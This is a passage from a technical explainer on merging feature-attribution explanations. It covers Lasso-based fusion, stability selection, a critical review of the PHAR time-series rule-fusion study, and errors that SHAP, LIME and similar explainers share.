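The zeros are easiest to explain when the features are orthonormal, meaning that they are uncorrelated and each one's squared values add up to one. Each coefficient then depends only on its own least-squares value b, and the Lasso minimises (b − β)² + λ|β|. For a positive b, the solution is b − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.2, every coefficient therefore moves 0.1 towards zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients instead, divides each one by 1 + λ:

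| Least squares | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso, λ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

As β rises from zero, the squared error at first falls at a rate of 2b, while the Lasso penalty rises at a rate of λ. For b = 0.05, the error falls at a rate of 0.1 but the penalty rises at a rate of 0.2, so the coefficient stays at zero. The ridge penalty λβ² is flat at zero, so the first small step adds almost no penalty and every feature keeps some weight.

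The Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, for example from 0.40 to 0.30. An analyst who wants to report the sizes of the coefficients can refit an ordinary regression on the selected features, as LIME does.

### From pooled candidates to one explanation

Mozolewski and colleagues use the Lasso to merge rules about time series. They take candidate conditions, such as "the signal at step 10 is between 3 and 5", from SHAP, LIME and Anchor. They code each condition as 1 if a sample meets it and 0 if not, fit the Lasso, and discard the conditions with coefficients close to zero. To apply this to ordinary features, the analyst pools the explainers' top-k sets, runs the model on many samples, regresses its output on the pooled features with the Lasso, and keeps those with non-zero coefficients.

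The response y has to be the model's output, because a regression on the real outcomes would explain the data instead of the model. Mozolewski and colleagues treat the predicted classes as the truth, although their formula doesn't define y. With more than two classes, the probability of the class being explained is a better response than the class number, because a regression would treat class 3 as three times class 1.

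The Lasso doesn't count votes. In the eight-feature example, where A to D are relevant, the three top-4 sets give a pool of seven candidates. Suppose that the features are orthonormal and the model's output has these least-squares coefficients:

| Candidate | Explainers that select it | Least squares | Lasso, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
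| D | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Lasso drops A, which all three explainers select, and gives the largest coefficient to D, which only one selects. The explainers and the Lasso may both be right about A, because a feature with a small slope can still contribute a lot to one prediction if its value is unusual. With a slope of 0.10 per standard deviation, a value three standard deviations above average contributes 0.30, which is explainer 1's score for A.

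The Lasso can also drop a feature because its effect isn't linear. Suppose a model predicts high risk for patients whose blood pressure is either very high or very low. Explainers may correctly give blood pressure a high score for a patient at either extreme, but a straight line fitted to all patients could be flat. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024), in *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, note that traditional selection methods rely on assumptions such as linear or additive relationships. Coding the candidates as conditions helps, because "blood pressure above 160" and "blood pressure below 90" can each have a positive coefficient.

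If the response is the probability of the predicted class, a condition with a negative coefficient is evidence against that class. Including it in a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the model predicts this class" would be misleading, so the analyst should leave it out or report it separately.

The explainers affect the result only by determining which features enter the pool. Here the pool contains every feature except H, so a Lasso on all eight features would give almost the same answer without running any explainers. Pooling is more useful with thousands of features, when the explainers can reduce them to a few dozen. In either case, a fair test compares the result with a Lasso on all the features, to show whether the explainers improved the selection.

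### One instance or the whole dataset

Mozolewski and colleagues fit the Lasso either separately for each instance or once for the whole dataset. A global fit selects the features that matter on average. Suppose a lending model gives business age a slope of 1 for the self-employed, who are 5% of applicants, and ignores it for everyone else. If business age is otherwise unrelated to the other features, its slope in a global regression is 0.05, and a penalty with λ = 0.2 removes the feature. A fit on samples that resemble one self-employed applicant would find the slope of 1.

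A local fit still needs many samples, because a single instance satisfies all the conditions in its own rules, so the analyst can't tell from it alone which of them matter. The samples can be similar real instances or altered copies. With altered copies, the analyst can switch each feature at random between the applicant's value and the average, and regress the output on the switches. Each coefficient then estimates the feature's contribution to this prediction instead of its slope. In the example above, A would have a coefficient of 0.30. If D's value were 0.2 standard deviations above average, its coefficient would be 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08, so increasing the penalty would now remove D before A.

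A global fit may also leave some instances without a rule. Mozolewski and colleagues assign these instances the most frequent rule for the predicted class or, if there is none, the most frequent rule overall. An instance may not satisfy the rule it receives. In the local version, they exclude instances without rules, so the global version can have a higher explained ratio just because it assigns these fallback rules.

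If several conditions on the same feature survive, both versions take the union of their intervals. For example, 3 to 5 and 4 to 8 become 3 to 8. The regression never tested this combined interval, so both versions measure the confidence of the final rule again.

### Why a Lasso penalty on explainer weights does nothing

It may seem natural to use the Lasso to choose explainers as well, by adding a penalty to the convex weights from the section on averaging. But convex weights are non-negative and add up to one, so

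Σ |wᵢ| = Σ wᵢ = 1

The penalty is λ for every possible set of weights, so it doesn't affect which set is chosen. Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016) prove more generally in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints* that no convex penalty can promote sparsity under these constraints.

The non-negativity constraint often makes optimised weights zero anyway. In the earlier example with two explainers, the error of the combination was a² + a + 2, where a is the weight on explainer 1. Without the constraint, the best weights would be −0.5 and 1.5, with an error of 1.75. With it, the best weights are 0 and 1, with an error of 2.

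Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, show that constraining the coefficients to be non-negative can work about as well as a Lasso penalty for some sets of predictors. The constraint isn't a general substitute, because if the predictors are orthonormal and the response is pure noise, it sets about half of the coefficients to exactly zero but the rest still fit the noise.

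An analyst who wants fewer explainers can fit the weights without a penalty and then set the small ones to zero. Li and colleagues prefer this to fitting a Lasso without the sum constraint and then rescaling the weights, which had considerably larger estimation errors in their experiments.

Another option is a concave penalty, which rewards unequal weights. Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging*, subtract λΣwᵢ² from the loss when weighting the models in an ensemble. In their classification tests, this removed 68% to 89% of the models, compared with 0% to 16% for a Lasso penalty. On one dataset, it reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of decision trees from 97.4% to 95.5%, although they describe the method as preserving or improving accuracy.

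Removing models from an ensemble makes it faster. Removing explainers saves less time if the weights differ between predictions, as in Decker and colleagues' method, because every explainer has to run before the analyst knows which ones get zero weight.

### Choosing λ

A larger λ selects fewer features. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the regression on part of the data, measuring its error on the rest, and picking the λ with the lowest error. When Tibshirani used a version of this on data from men with prostate cancer, the Lasso kept three of eight predictors.

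The Lasso usually keeps too many features when λ is chosen for the best prediction, because a few irrelevant ones with small coefficients barely harm prediction. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, demonstrated this with 4,088 gene measurements on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2. They left six genes associated with vitamin production unchanged and shuffled the values of the rest across samples, so the shuffled genes could carry no information. The Lasso with a cross-validated λ still selected 14 shuffled genes.

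For an explanation, lowering λ until the Lasso selects a chosen number of features often makes more sense. The result can then also be compared with other strategies that select the same number. A single λ for all local fits would be too strict for some predictions and too lenient for others, as with the versions of LIME that Decker and colleagues combined.

Values of λ from different studies are rarely comparable, partly because some software divides the squared error by twice the number of samples. With standardised features, coefficients then move towards zero by λ instead of λ/2, so λ = 0.2 would change the four coefficients in the first table to 0.20, 0.05, 0 and 0. The units of the output also matter, because switching from probabilities to percentages multiplies every coefficient by 100 but leaves λ unchanged.

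### Correlated candidates

If two candidates are identical, the Lasso doesn't favor either, because coefficients of 0.30 and 0, 0 and 0.30, or 0.15 and 0.15 give the same predictions and the same penalty. If they are nearly identical, small chance variations in the sample determine which one it selects. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for a simple case with two equally good measurements of a hidden variable and one weaker feature. With large samples, the Lasso tends to select one of the two measurements first, each with equal probability, then the weaker feature, and only then the other measurement.

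Dropping one of two correlated features harms an explanation more than it harms prediction, and correlated features complicate every kind of ranking. Pooling also creates near-duplicates, because SHAP and LIME may propose slightly different intervals for the same time step. It hardly matters which of these the Lasso keeps, since both refer to the same part of the signal.

The elastic net adds a ridge penalty, which grows with the sum of the squared coefficients, to the Lasso penalty. For the identical candidates, that sum is 0.09 with coefficients of 0.30 and 0 but 0.045 with 0.15 each, so the elastic net divides the weight equally and keeps both. The group Lasso penalises the size of a whole group of coefficients, so it keeps or drops the group together. It suits columns that encode one feature, such as the categories of housing status, but the analyst has to define the groups.

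Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed stability selection, which runs the Lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that the Lasso selects in a large share of the runs. They suggest 100 runs and a cut-off π for that share between 0.6 and 0.9. On the gene data, the first four genes it selected were among the six unshuffled ones. When they also varied each gene's penalty at random in every run, all six came ahead of every shuffled gene.

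Stability selection also limits the expected number of false selections V. With p candidates, of which the Lasso selects q on average per run,

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

With 40 pooled candidates, a cut-off of 0.9 and four selections per run, the limit is 16/(0.8 × 40) = 0.5. With ten selections per run, it rises to 3.1. The proof assumes that the Lasso does at least as well as random guessing and that every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be selected. Pooled candidates probably violate the second assumption, because some irrelevant features will correlate with relevant ones and others won't. Many users don't apply the limit. *Comparison of the LASSO and Integrative LASSO with Penalty Factors (IPF-LASSO) methods* (2024) notes that they often just pick a cut-off to stabilise the results.

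Stability selection can make the problem of correlated features worse. If the Lasso picks each of two near-duplicates in half the runs, both have a selection rate of 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.6 removes both. Faletto and Bien simulated ten noisy measurements of one important hidden variable, ten weaker relevant features and 80 irrelevant ones. The ten measurements were the most useful features for prediction, but the Lasso selected them less often than many of the weaker ones. To fix this, they group correlated features and count a run towards the group if the Lasso selects any of its members. An explanation can then name the group instead of an arbitrary member.

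### How this differs from LIME and RuleFit

LIME uses the Lasso inside a single explainer to choose among all the features of one input. In fusion, the Lasso chooses among candidates that several explainers have proposed. If the analyst fits the fusion Lasso on altered copies of one instance, the result is close to LIME restricted to a shortlist of features, so LIME with the same number of features is an essential baseline for this local version.

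RuleFit (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) is more similar to the rule-based version. It grows many small decision trees, turns the path to each node into a rule coded as 0 or 1, adds the original features, and fits a Lasso to the outcomes. RuleFit gets its candidates from trees instead of explainers, and its result is itself a predictive model. An analyst can use it to explain another model by fitting it to that model's predictions instead of the outcomes.

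RuleFit's candidate rules can combine several conditions, whereas Mozolewski and colleagues split their rules into single conditions. Suppose a model predicts that a drug helps patients under 60 and harms older patients by the same amount. If both groups are equally large and equally likely to take the drug, the drug's average effect is zero. A Lasso on single conditions would keep age and drop the drug, while RuleFit could keep the rule "takes the drug and is over 60".

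### Tests against known relevant features

The shuffled-gene experiment tests the Lasso on its own. In a larger test, *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues compared the Lasso with five explainers, including LIME and DeepLIFT, and with three methods that select features while a neural network trains. They simulated genetic data with 20, 100 or 500 relevant features among 26,000 gene measurements or 350,000 genetic variants. The relationships were linear, curved or based on interactions.

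Two of the three built-in methods did best overall. Meng and colleagues conclude that classical methods remain competitive when few features matter and their effects are nearly linear. They also conclude that explainers are more useful for checking a model than for selecting features.

These results give only limited support to using the Lasso for fusion. Meng and colleagues tested each method separately and did not pool the explainers' candidates. They also measured recovery of the features that generated the data, but a trained network may not use those features. Their main measure was feature recall among the top 2% of features. For gene measurements, that is 520 features, far too many for an explanation. If 20 of them were relevant, even perfect recall would give a feature precision below 4%.

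## A comparison of six strategies on time-series rules

Mozolewski and colleagues compared their Lasso strategy with five other ways of merging explanations on 43 public datasets of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as the voltage of a heartbeat. Their framework, PHAR (Post-hoc Attribution Rules), merges rules instead of scores. A rule gives a range for the signal at certain time steps. For example, if the signal is between 0.15 and 0.97 at step 22 and at most 0.23 at step 51, the model predicts class 0.

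For each dataset, they trained a neural network of the same design on 75% of the series and kept 25% as a test set. In the eight datasets that record several signals at once, a feature is one signal at one time step. Some of the networks were poor, with accuracy below 60%, but this is less of a problem because PHAR scores a rule by how well it matches the network's predictions, not the true classes.

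### How scores become interval rules

Anchor already produces rules. SHAP and LIME score every time step, so PHAR has to select the important steps and find an interval for each.

To select the steps, PHAR collects the absolute scores from all training series and uses a percentile, such as the 90th, as the threshold. A step enters the rule for a series if its absolute score reaches the threshold, which can be the same for the whole dataset or different for each step. With a single threshold, a series whose scores are all low gets no rule, which reduces the explained ratio. Because PHAR ignores the signs of the scores, a step can enter the rule even if its score counts against the predicted class.

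To find the intervals, PHAR replaces the values at all the selected steps at once with random values from a range around the originals. It runs the model on 1,000 to 10,000 such copies and looks for intervals in which the prediction stays the same. In the 2025 paper, the width of the range is a multiple of the standard deviation of the explanation scores, which have different units from the signal. *Beyond Heatmaps* (Mozolewski, 2026), a set of slides on a retitled version of the study, uses the standard deviation of the signal instead, which makes more sense.

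The intervals can't express how time steps depend on each other. Suppose a model predicts class A whenever the values at two steps add up to less than 10, and PHAR samples both values between 0 and 10. Some samples that keep the prediction have a value near 10 at one step and near 0 at the other. If the intervals span every sample that keeps the prediction, both run from about 0 to 10. A series with 9 at both steps then satisfies the rule, although the model puts it in a different class.

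The sampling also leaves all the other time steps unchanged, but another series that satisfies the rule can have any values at those steps. PHAR therefore measures the confidence and rule coverage of each finished rule on the real series in the test set.

### The objective

PHAR combines confidence, rule coverage and length into one score:

M = rule coverage × confidence

It then multiplies M by up to three penalties: confidence/0.5 if the confidence is below 0.5, coverage/0.01 if the rule coverage is below 0.01, and 10 divided by the number of conditions if the rule has more than ten. A series without a rule scores zero, and the result for a dataset is the average over all series. Mozolewski and colleagues base the limit of ten conditions partly on an old estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory.

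An automatic search finds the percentile, the type of threshold, the width of the sampling range and the number of samples that give the highest M.

Confidence has little influence on this objective. For rules that avoid the penalties, confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so it can change M by at most a factor of two, while rule coverage can easily vary by a factor of ten. M therefore mainly rewards short, general rules. The coverage penalty often has no effect, because the test series being explained should satisfy the rule, which gives a coverage of at least 0.01 in a test set of 100 series or fewer.

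### What each strategy keeps

The strategies start from the rules that SHAP, LIME and Anchor give for the same series:

| Strategy | Conditions kept | Interval for a shared time step |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Steps that appear in every rule | Overlap of the intervals |
| Union | Steps that appear in any rule | From the lowest to the highest limit |
| Weighted | Steps whose weighted presence exceeds a threshold | From the lowest to the highest limit |
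| Local Lasso | Conditions with non-zero coefficients in a regression for one series | From the lowest to the highest limit |
| Global Lasso | Conditions with non-zero coefficients in one regression for all series | From the lowest to the highest limit |
| Best | The whole rule with the highest confidence | Unchanged |

The intervals for a shared step should always overlap, because each of them contains the value of the series being explained.

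Mozolewski and colleagues also ran the weighted and Lasso strategies on one explainer at a time. In this case the weighted strategy returns the explainer's rule unchanged, because every step in the rule has a weighted presence of 1. The Lasso can still remove conditions from the rule.

### Why a union lowers rule coverage

The names of the strategies are misleading. A series has to meet every condition in a rule, so taking the union of conditions usually makes the rule apply to fewer series.

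Suppose SHAP's rule requires a value between 3 and 5 at step 10, which 30 of 100 series have, and LIME's rule requires a value below 2 at step 20, which 40 have. The union of these conditions requires both, so it selects the intersection of the two groups of series. That intersection contains at most 30 series, and only 12 if the conditions are independent. A rule that joined the conditions with "or" would cover 58 series, again assuming independence.

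An intersection usually has the opposite effect because dropping conditions makes a rule easier to satisfy. At steps that both rules use, however, a union widens the intervals and an intersection narrows them. If two rules used the same steps, their union would cover at least as many series as either rule. But explainers often select different steps, so the added conditions usually affect coverage more than the wider intervals do.

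### Eight rules for one heartbeat

ECG200 contains 200 recordings of single heartbeats, each with 96 time steps, from either a normal heart or one with a myocardial infarction (heart attack). Mozolewski and colleagues print the rules for heartbeat 21 in the test set. The last column in this table applies the formula for M to their figures:

| Rule | Conditions | Confidence | Rule coverage | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
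| Anchor | 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
| SHAP | 14 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| LIME | 36 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Union of Anchor and SHAP | 16 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Union of LIME and SHAP | 49 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Local Lasso, LIME and SHAP | 15 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Local Lasso, all three | 15 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.013 |
| Best of all three (LIME's rule) | 36 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.006 |

Anchor's rule requires only that the value be at most 0.58 standard deviations above the average at step 42 and at most 0.23 above it at step 51. SHAP selects an early dip and the peak around steps 22 to 30, while LIME mostly selects steps from 36 onwards. SHAP and LIME share only step 22.

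The paper doesn't print an intersection for this heartbeat, but we can derive it from the three rules. No step appears in all three, so their intersection is empty. The intersection of LIME and SHAP is the single condition that the value at step 22 lies between 0.20 and 0.93. A weighted vote with a threshold of 0.5 and confidence as the weight would keep steps 22, 42 and 51, each of which two explainers share.

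The perfect confidence of seven of these rules is much weaker evidence than it looks. A quarter of the 200 recordings is 50, so a rule with a coverage of 0.02 applies to one heartbeat, which must be heartbeat 21 itself. A rule that only its own series satisfies automatically has a confidence of 1. Anchor's rule applies to ten heartbeats, and the model gives nine of them the rule's class. Without heartbeat 21, Anchor's rule would be right for eight of nine, and the other rules would have no confidence value because no other heartbeat satisfies them.

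Only one test case satisfies SHAP's intervals, and it also satisfies Anchor's, so the union of Anchor and SHAP has the same coverage as SHAP, as Mozolewski and colleagues say. For three of the eight rules, they plot a heartbeat from the opposite class to show where it breaks the conditions. This shows little about SHAP's rule, because all 49 other heartbeats break it, including those in the same class.

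The "best" strategy made a doubtful choice here. It chose LIME's rule, which had 36 conditions and a confidence based on one heartbeat, over Anchor's, which had two conditions and a confidence based on ten. SHAP tied with LIME on confidence and had fewer than half as many conditions, but a fixed order of explainers broke the tie in LIME's favour.

### Results on 43 datasets

This table lists the medians for each strategy, where "unfused" means the original rules of single explainers. Like the paper, all tables in this section report M multiplied by 100.

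| Strategy | Confidence | Rule coverage | Explained ratio | Conditions | M × 100 | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.94 | 0.06 | 100% | 42.6 | 1.7 | 57 |
| Intersection | 0.81 | 0.13 | 70.0% | 5.8 | 3.9 | 57 |
| Weighted | 0.90 | 0.15 | 93.8% | 22.7 | 6.2 | 137 |
| Local Lasso | 0.94 | 0.12 | 100% | 6.7 | 5.3 | 137 |
| Global Lasso | 0.66 | 0.33 | 46.9% | 0.8 | 6.5 | 137 |
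| Best | 0.97 | 0.10 | 100% | 28.4 | 5.6 | 57 |
| Unfused | 0.86 | 0.14 | 93.8% | 22.5 | 4.7 | 80 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because they cover different datasets and explainers. The 57 results come from 27 datasets. LIME was combined with SHAP on all 27, and the three combinations that include Anchor were run on ten of them. The 137 results add 80 runs on a single explainer, so more than half of the weighted and Lasso results don't merge explainers. The 137 also include 15 datasets on which only Anchor ran. Because Anchor's rules are much shorter than the others, including these datasets would by itself make the Lasso's rules look shorter than the union's.

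The paired tests are more informative because they compare each strategy with unfused rules on the same datasets. Each cell in the next table gives the median for the unfused rules, followed by the median for the strategy. An asterisk marks a difference with p < 0.05.

| Strategy | Confidence | Rule coverage | Explained ratio | Conditions | M × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.85, 0.94* | 0.17, 0.06* | 87%, 100%* | 23.6, 42.6* | 5.5, 1.8* |
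| Intersection | 0.85, 0.83* | 0.17, 0.16 | 90%, 70%* | 23.6, 6.1* | 5.5, 3.9 |
| Weighted | 0.85, 0.88* | 0.17, 0.17 | 90%, 90% | 23.6, 23.9 | 5.5, 6.3* |
| Local Lasso | 0.84, 0.88* | 0.18, 0.17 | 90%, 93%* | 10.7, 5.1* | 5.7, 7.6* |
| Global Lasso | 0.85, 0.68* | 0.19, 0.34* | 92%, 53%* | 9.3, 1.0* | 5.4, 6.9 |
| Best | 0.85, 0.97* | 0.17, 0.11* | 87%, 100%* | 23.6, 27.5* | 5.5, 5.6 |

Most of these tests cover 27 datasets for the union, intersection, weighted and best strategies, 40 for the local Lasso and 43 for the global Lasso. The weighted strategy ran on all 43, but 16 of them had only one explainer. On those 16 it would return the same rules, and the test seems to have dropped the ties.

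The union nearly doubled the number of conditions and, because conditions are joined by "and", cut rule coverage by about two thirds. Its confidence rose, but the heartbeat example shows that this can happen without the explanation getting better, because a rule with more conditions comes closer to describing only its own series. The union and the best strategy gave every series a rule on the median dataset because they need only one explainer to provide one.

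The local Lasso halved the number of conditions and slightly raised confidence without a significant change in rule coverage. Its higher M comes at least partly from the length penalty, since cutting a rule from 24 conditions to 10 multiplies M by 2.4 on its own. Mozolewski and colleagues also report confidence × rule coverage × explained ratio, which has no length penalty. On that measure, the Lasso's median was slightly below that of the unfused rules (10.4 against 11.0). The paired difference was significant (p = 0.026), but it may not point in the same direction as the medians, so it's unclear which did better.

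The weighted strategy hardly changed the rules. Its improvement in M (p = 0.009) narrowly missed significance after a Bonferroni correction for testing six strategies (0.05/6 = 0.0083).

The results for the global Lasso don't fit its description. This strategy should give a fallback rule to any series that has none, yet about half of the series ended up without a rule. The average number of conditions should also be at least one, because it is supposed to include only series with rules, but the median in the earlier table is 0.8. The regression may have removed every condition for so many series that the most frequent rule, which serves as the fallback, was itself empty. Every series satisfies an empty rule, so if the study scored some empty rules, that would also help explain the high coverage and low confidence.

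### Claims that the tables contradict

Mozolewski and colleagues write that the union, weighted, Lasso and best strategies consistently improved confidence, rule coverage and the explained ratio. But in their tests, rule coverage fell significantly with the union and best strategies and didn't change significantly with the Lasso and weighted strategies. Only the global Lasso raised it. The weighted strategy didn't significantly change the explained ratio either.

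They also name the Lasso, weighted and "best" strategies as the ones that most improved their three compound measures: M, confidence × explained ratio, and confidence × rule coverage × explained ratio. But the "best" strategy significantly improved only confidence × explained ratio. Its p-values on the other two were 0.55 and 0.39.

Some of the follow-up Nemenyi tests appear to be mislabelled. On M, they show no difference between the union and the unfused rules (p = 0.90), but a significant difference between the best strategy and everything else. Yet the union's median is far behind that of the unfused rules, while the best strategy's is level with it. The tests also show no difference in length between unfused and local Lasso rules (p = 0.90), although the Lasso rules are much shorter. Swapping the labels "union" and "best" would remove the conflict on M. Swapping "unfused" and "intersection"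 as well would reduce the conflict on length, but the difference would still not be significant (p = 0.11).

With either set of labels, neither the local Lasso nor the weighted strategy differs significantly from the unfused rules on M. The Nemenyi test corrects for the number of comparisons, so it is stricter than separate paired tests. The evidence that these two strategies improve the main objective is therefore weaker than the asterisks in the table suggest.

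### Anchor alone against the combinations

The unfused rules in the paired tests come from whichever explainers ran on a dataset, so they are a weaker baseline than the best single explainer. On M, the best single explainer was Anchor. All three explainers ran on ten datasets, where the medians were:

| | M × 100 | Confidence | Rule coverage | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 17.3 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 1.6 |
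| Anchor and SHAP | 11.0 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 4.6 |
| Anchor and LIME | 9.9 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 7.3 |
| All three | 7.6 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| LIME and SHAP | 5.8 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 12.2 |

Every combination scored significantly lower than Anchor on both M and rule coverage. Mozolewski and colleagues, however, describe the M results only as "no significant gains" and write that most combinations improved coverage. Only Anchor with SHAP significantly improved confidence (p = 0.014).

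These figures pool all six strategies, including the union, which did badly on M, so a particular strategy, such as a Lasso on Anchor and SHAP, could still match or beat Anchor. The objective also suits Anchor, which searches for rules with high coverage and usually needs only a couple of conditions.

SHAP and LIME had an advantage of their own, because the automatic search tuned their conversion to maximise M, while Anchor's rules don't go through that conversion. On the same ten datasets, Anchor's original rules still had a median M of 16.9, compared with 6.9 for SHAP and 5.0 for LIME. Both differences were significant. Mozolewski and colleagues call Anchor's lead a "slight advantage" and conclude that SHAP and LIME perform comparably to it. That conclusion is fair for confidence and the explained ratio, where the tests found no significant differences, but not for M.

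Their best argument for SHAP and LIME is that these methods give both upper and lower limits over longer stretches, so a cardiologist could see which part of the heartbeat the model relies on. M doesn't measure this advantage. Anchor's rules often set only an upper or a lower limit at isolated steps, which shows little of the signal's shape. Anchor is also slow on long series.

### Weaknesses in the design

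The best strategy selects the rule with the highest confidence, so its confidence of 0.97 is largely a result of that selection. Its confidence was higher than that of the unfused rules on all 27 datasets in the paired test. This is expected, because the highest of several numbers can't be lower than their average. A fair test would measure the selected rule's confidence on series that weren't used to select it.

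The same problem affects the conversion of SHAP and LIME scores. The settings are chosen to maximise M on the test set, and the paper then reports M, confidence and coverage on the same set. The neural network was not trained on those series, but the rules were fitted to them, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on new data.

The strategies also produce rules of very different lengths, and the study has no random baseline. A control could pick 40 time steps at random and draw a narrow interval around the series' own value at each. Such a rule would exclude nearly every other series and have a confidence close to 1. Without this control, the union's high confidence isn't evidence that SHAP and LIME selected the right steps. Leaving the explained series out of the confidence calculation would fix part of the problem.

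The 2026 slides describe the evaluation differently but don't add new results for the six strategies. Mozolewski now says that the rules are scored on a "rule extraction set", but the medians are unchanged. Mozolewski also criticizes the union more strongly, describing it as "severe rule bloating".

The slides also contain two comparisons that favour SHAP. In the first, SHAP's rules have a median confidence of 94% and Anchor's 87%, but those medians come from different sets of datasets. On the ten datasets that both explainers share, the figures are 94% and 88%, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.77). In the second, SHAP's rules have a median of 4.5 conditions and LIME's 5.4, but those figures mix the original rules with versions shortened by the Lasso. On the 27 datasets where both ran, the original rules had a median of 21 conditions for SHAP and 9.5 for LIME.

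Open-Box, a follow-up method described in the slides, has a better evaluation. It combines the rules for many individual cases into one global model and resolves conflicts between rules with explicit policies, such as voting or taking the most confident rule. Mozolewski and colleagues used 60% of the data for training, 30% for extracting rules and 10% for the final test. Across 37 datasets, the rules applied to about 99% of the new cases, with about 90% accuracy on those cases. This shows that rules from individual explanations can work on unseen data, but it isn't a test of the six merging strategies.

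### Whether shorter rules are easier to read

Mozolewski and colleagues didn't test the rules with domain experts, and they list the link between a rule's complexity and its perceived clarity as an open question. They also didn't measure whether similar series get similar rules.

The number of conditions may be a poor measure of how hard a rule is to read, because a reader can take in neighbouring time steps together. SHAP's 14 conditions for heartbeat 21 form three stretches of the signal, and Mozolewski's slides present them as three statements: mid-low at steps 4 to 6, low at steps 10 and 11, and mid-high at steps 22 to 30. The union of LIME and SHAP has 49 conditions in eight stretches. The Lasso reduces these to 15 conditions, but it often keeps every second or third step, which leaves about a dozen separate stretches. On a plot, the union could therefore be easier to follow than the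 Lasso's shorter rule.

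## Errors that combining does not remove

Combining explainers works best when their errors differ, because opposite errors partly cancel. Errors that all the explainers share stay in the result, as the decomposition for averages showed. Explainers can share an error if they use the same baseline, gradients or unrealistic inputs. They will then also agree, so an analyst who relies on agreement won't notice the error.

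### Agreement without accuracy

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared explainers' attributions with measured effects inside the language model GPT-2 Small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of them active at a time. They trained a probe on these features, a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and explained it with SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient times the difference between input and baseline. Then they increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how far the model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" shifted.

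The table gives the rank correlations between scores and measured effects. Importance compares absolute sizes, and direction compares signed values.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × difference | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
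| Neural network | Gradient × difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |

For the linear probe, the three explainers give the same result because they all reduce to the same formula, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Their average, intersection and majority vote therefore match the output of any one of them. The probe's raw weights matched the direction of the effects much better, but the three explainers would outvote them.

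The poor result on direction probably comes from the shared baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to random. Scores for single sentences matched the direction better than the averaged scores did (0.14 against −0.31 for features active in the sentence).

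The three explainers use different formulas for the neural network probe. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but none matched the direction of the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed also deleted the only emotional word from a sentence and checked whether the scores identified the features that changed. The explainers and the probe weights all did about as well as chance.

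This evidence is limited because the explainers describe the probe, while the test changes the language model, so an accurate explanation of the probe could still score badly. The importance results are also fragile. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test on ten random draws of 20 features, they found no significant correlation after correcting for the number of tests.

### Inputs that don't occur in the data

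LIME and KernelSHAP can evaluate a model on impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of employment. Training doesn't determine how the model behaves on such inputs, but that behaviour affects the attribution scores.

Suppose two features are always nearly equal in the data, and a model outputs

f(x) = x₁ + 5x₁(x₁ − x₂)

On real inputs the last term is close to zero, so the output is almost exactly x₁. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), SHAP switches the features one at a time and evaluates the model at (1, 0), where the output is 6. SHAP's scores are 3.5 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because, although it computes gradients only on the line x₁ = x₂, those gradients depend on how the model behaves just off that line. Averaging the two methods or intersecting their top features would keep the large negative score for x₂, which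 comes from a term that hardly affects any real prediction.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that shuffling features is misleading when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. In *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), the SHAP and LIME rankings stayed close to each other as correlation grew, while the ranking from the paper's own method moved away from both. SHAP and LIME can therefore still agree when features are strongly correlated, which is when the risk of unrealistic inputs is greatest. The result doesn't show which ranking was right.

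*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes shuffling only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict, which keeps the new points close to the data. The resulting score measures the unique information in each feature, so two features that are near-copies of each other may both get low scores.

### Features that help without being informative

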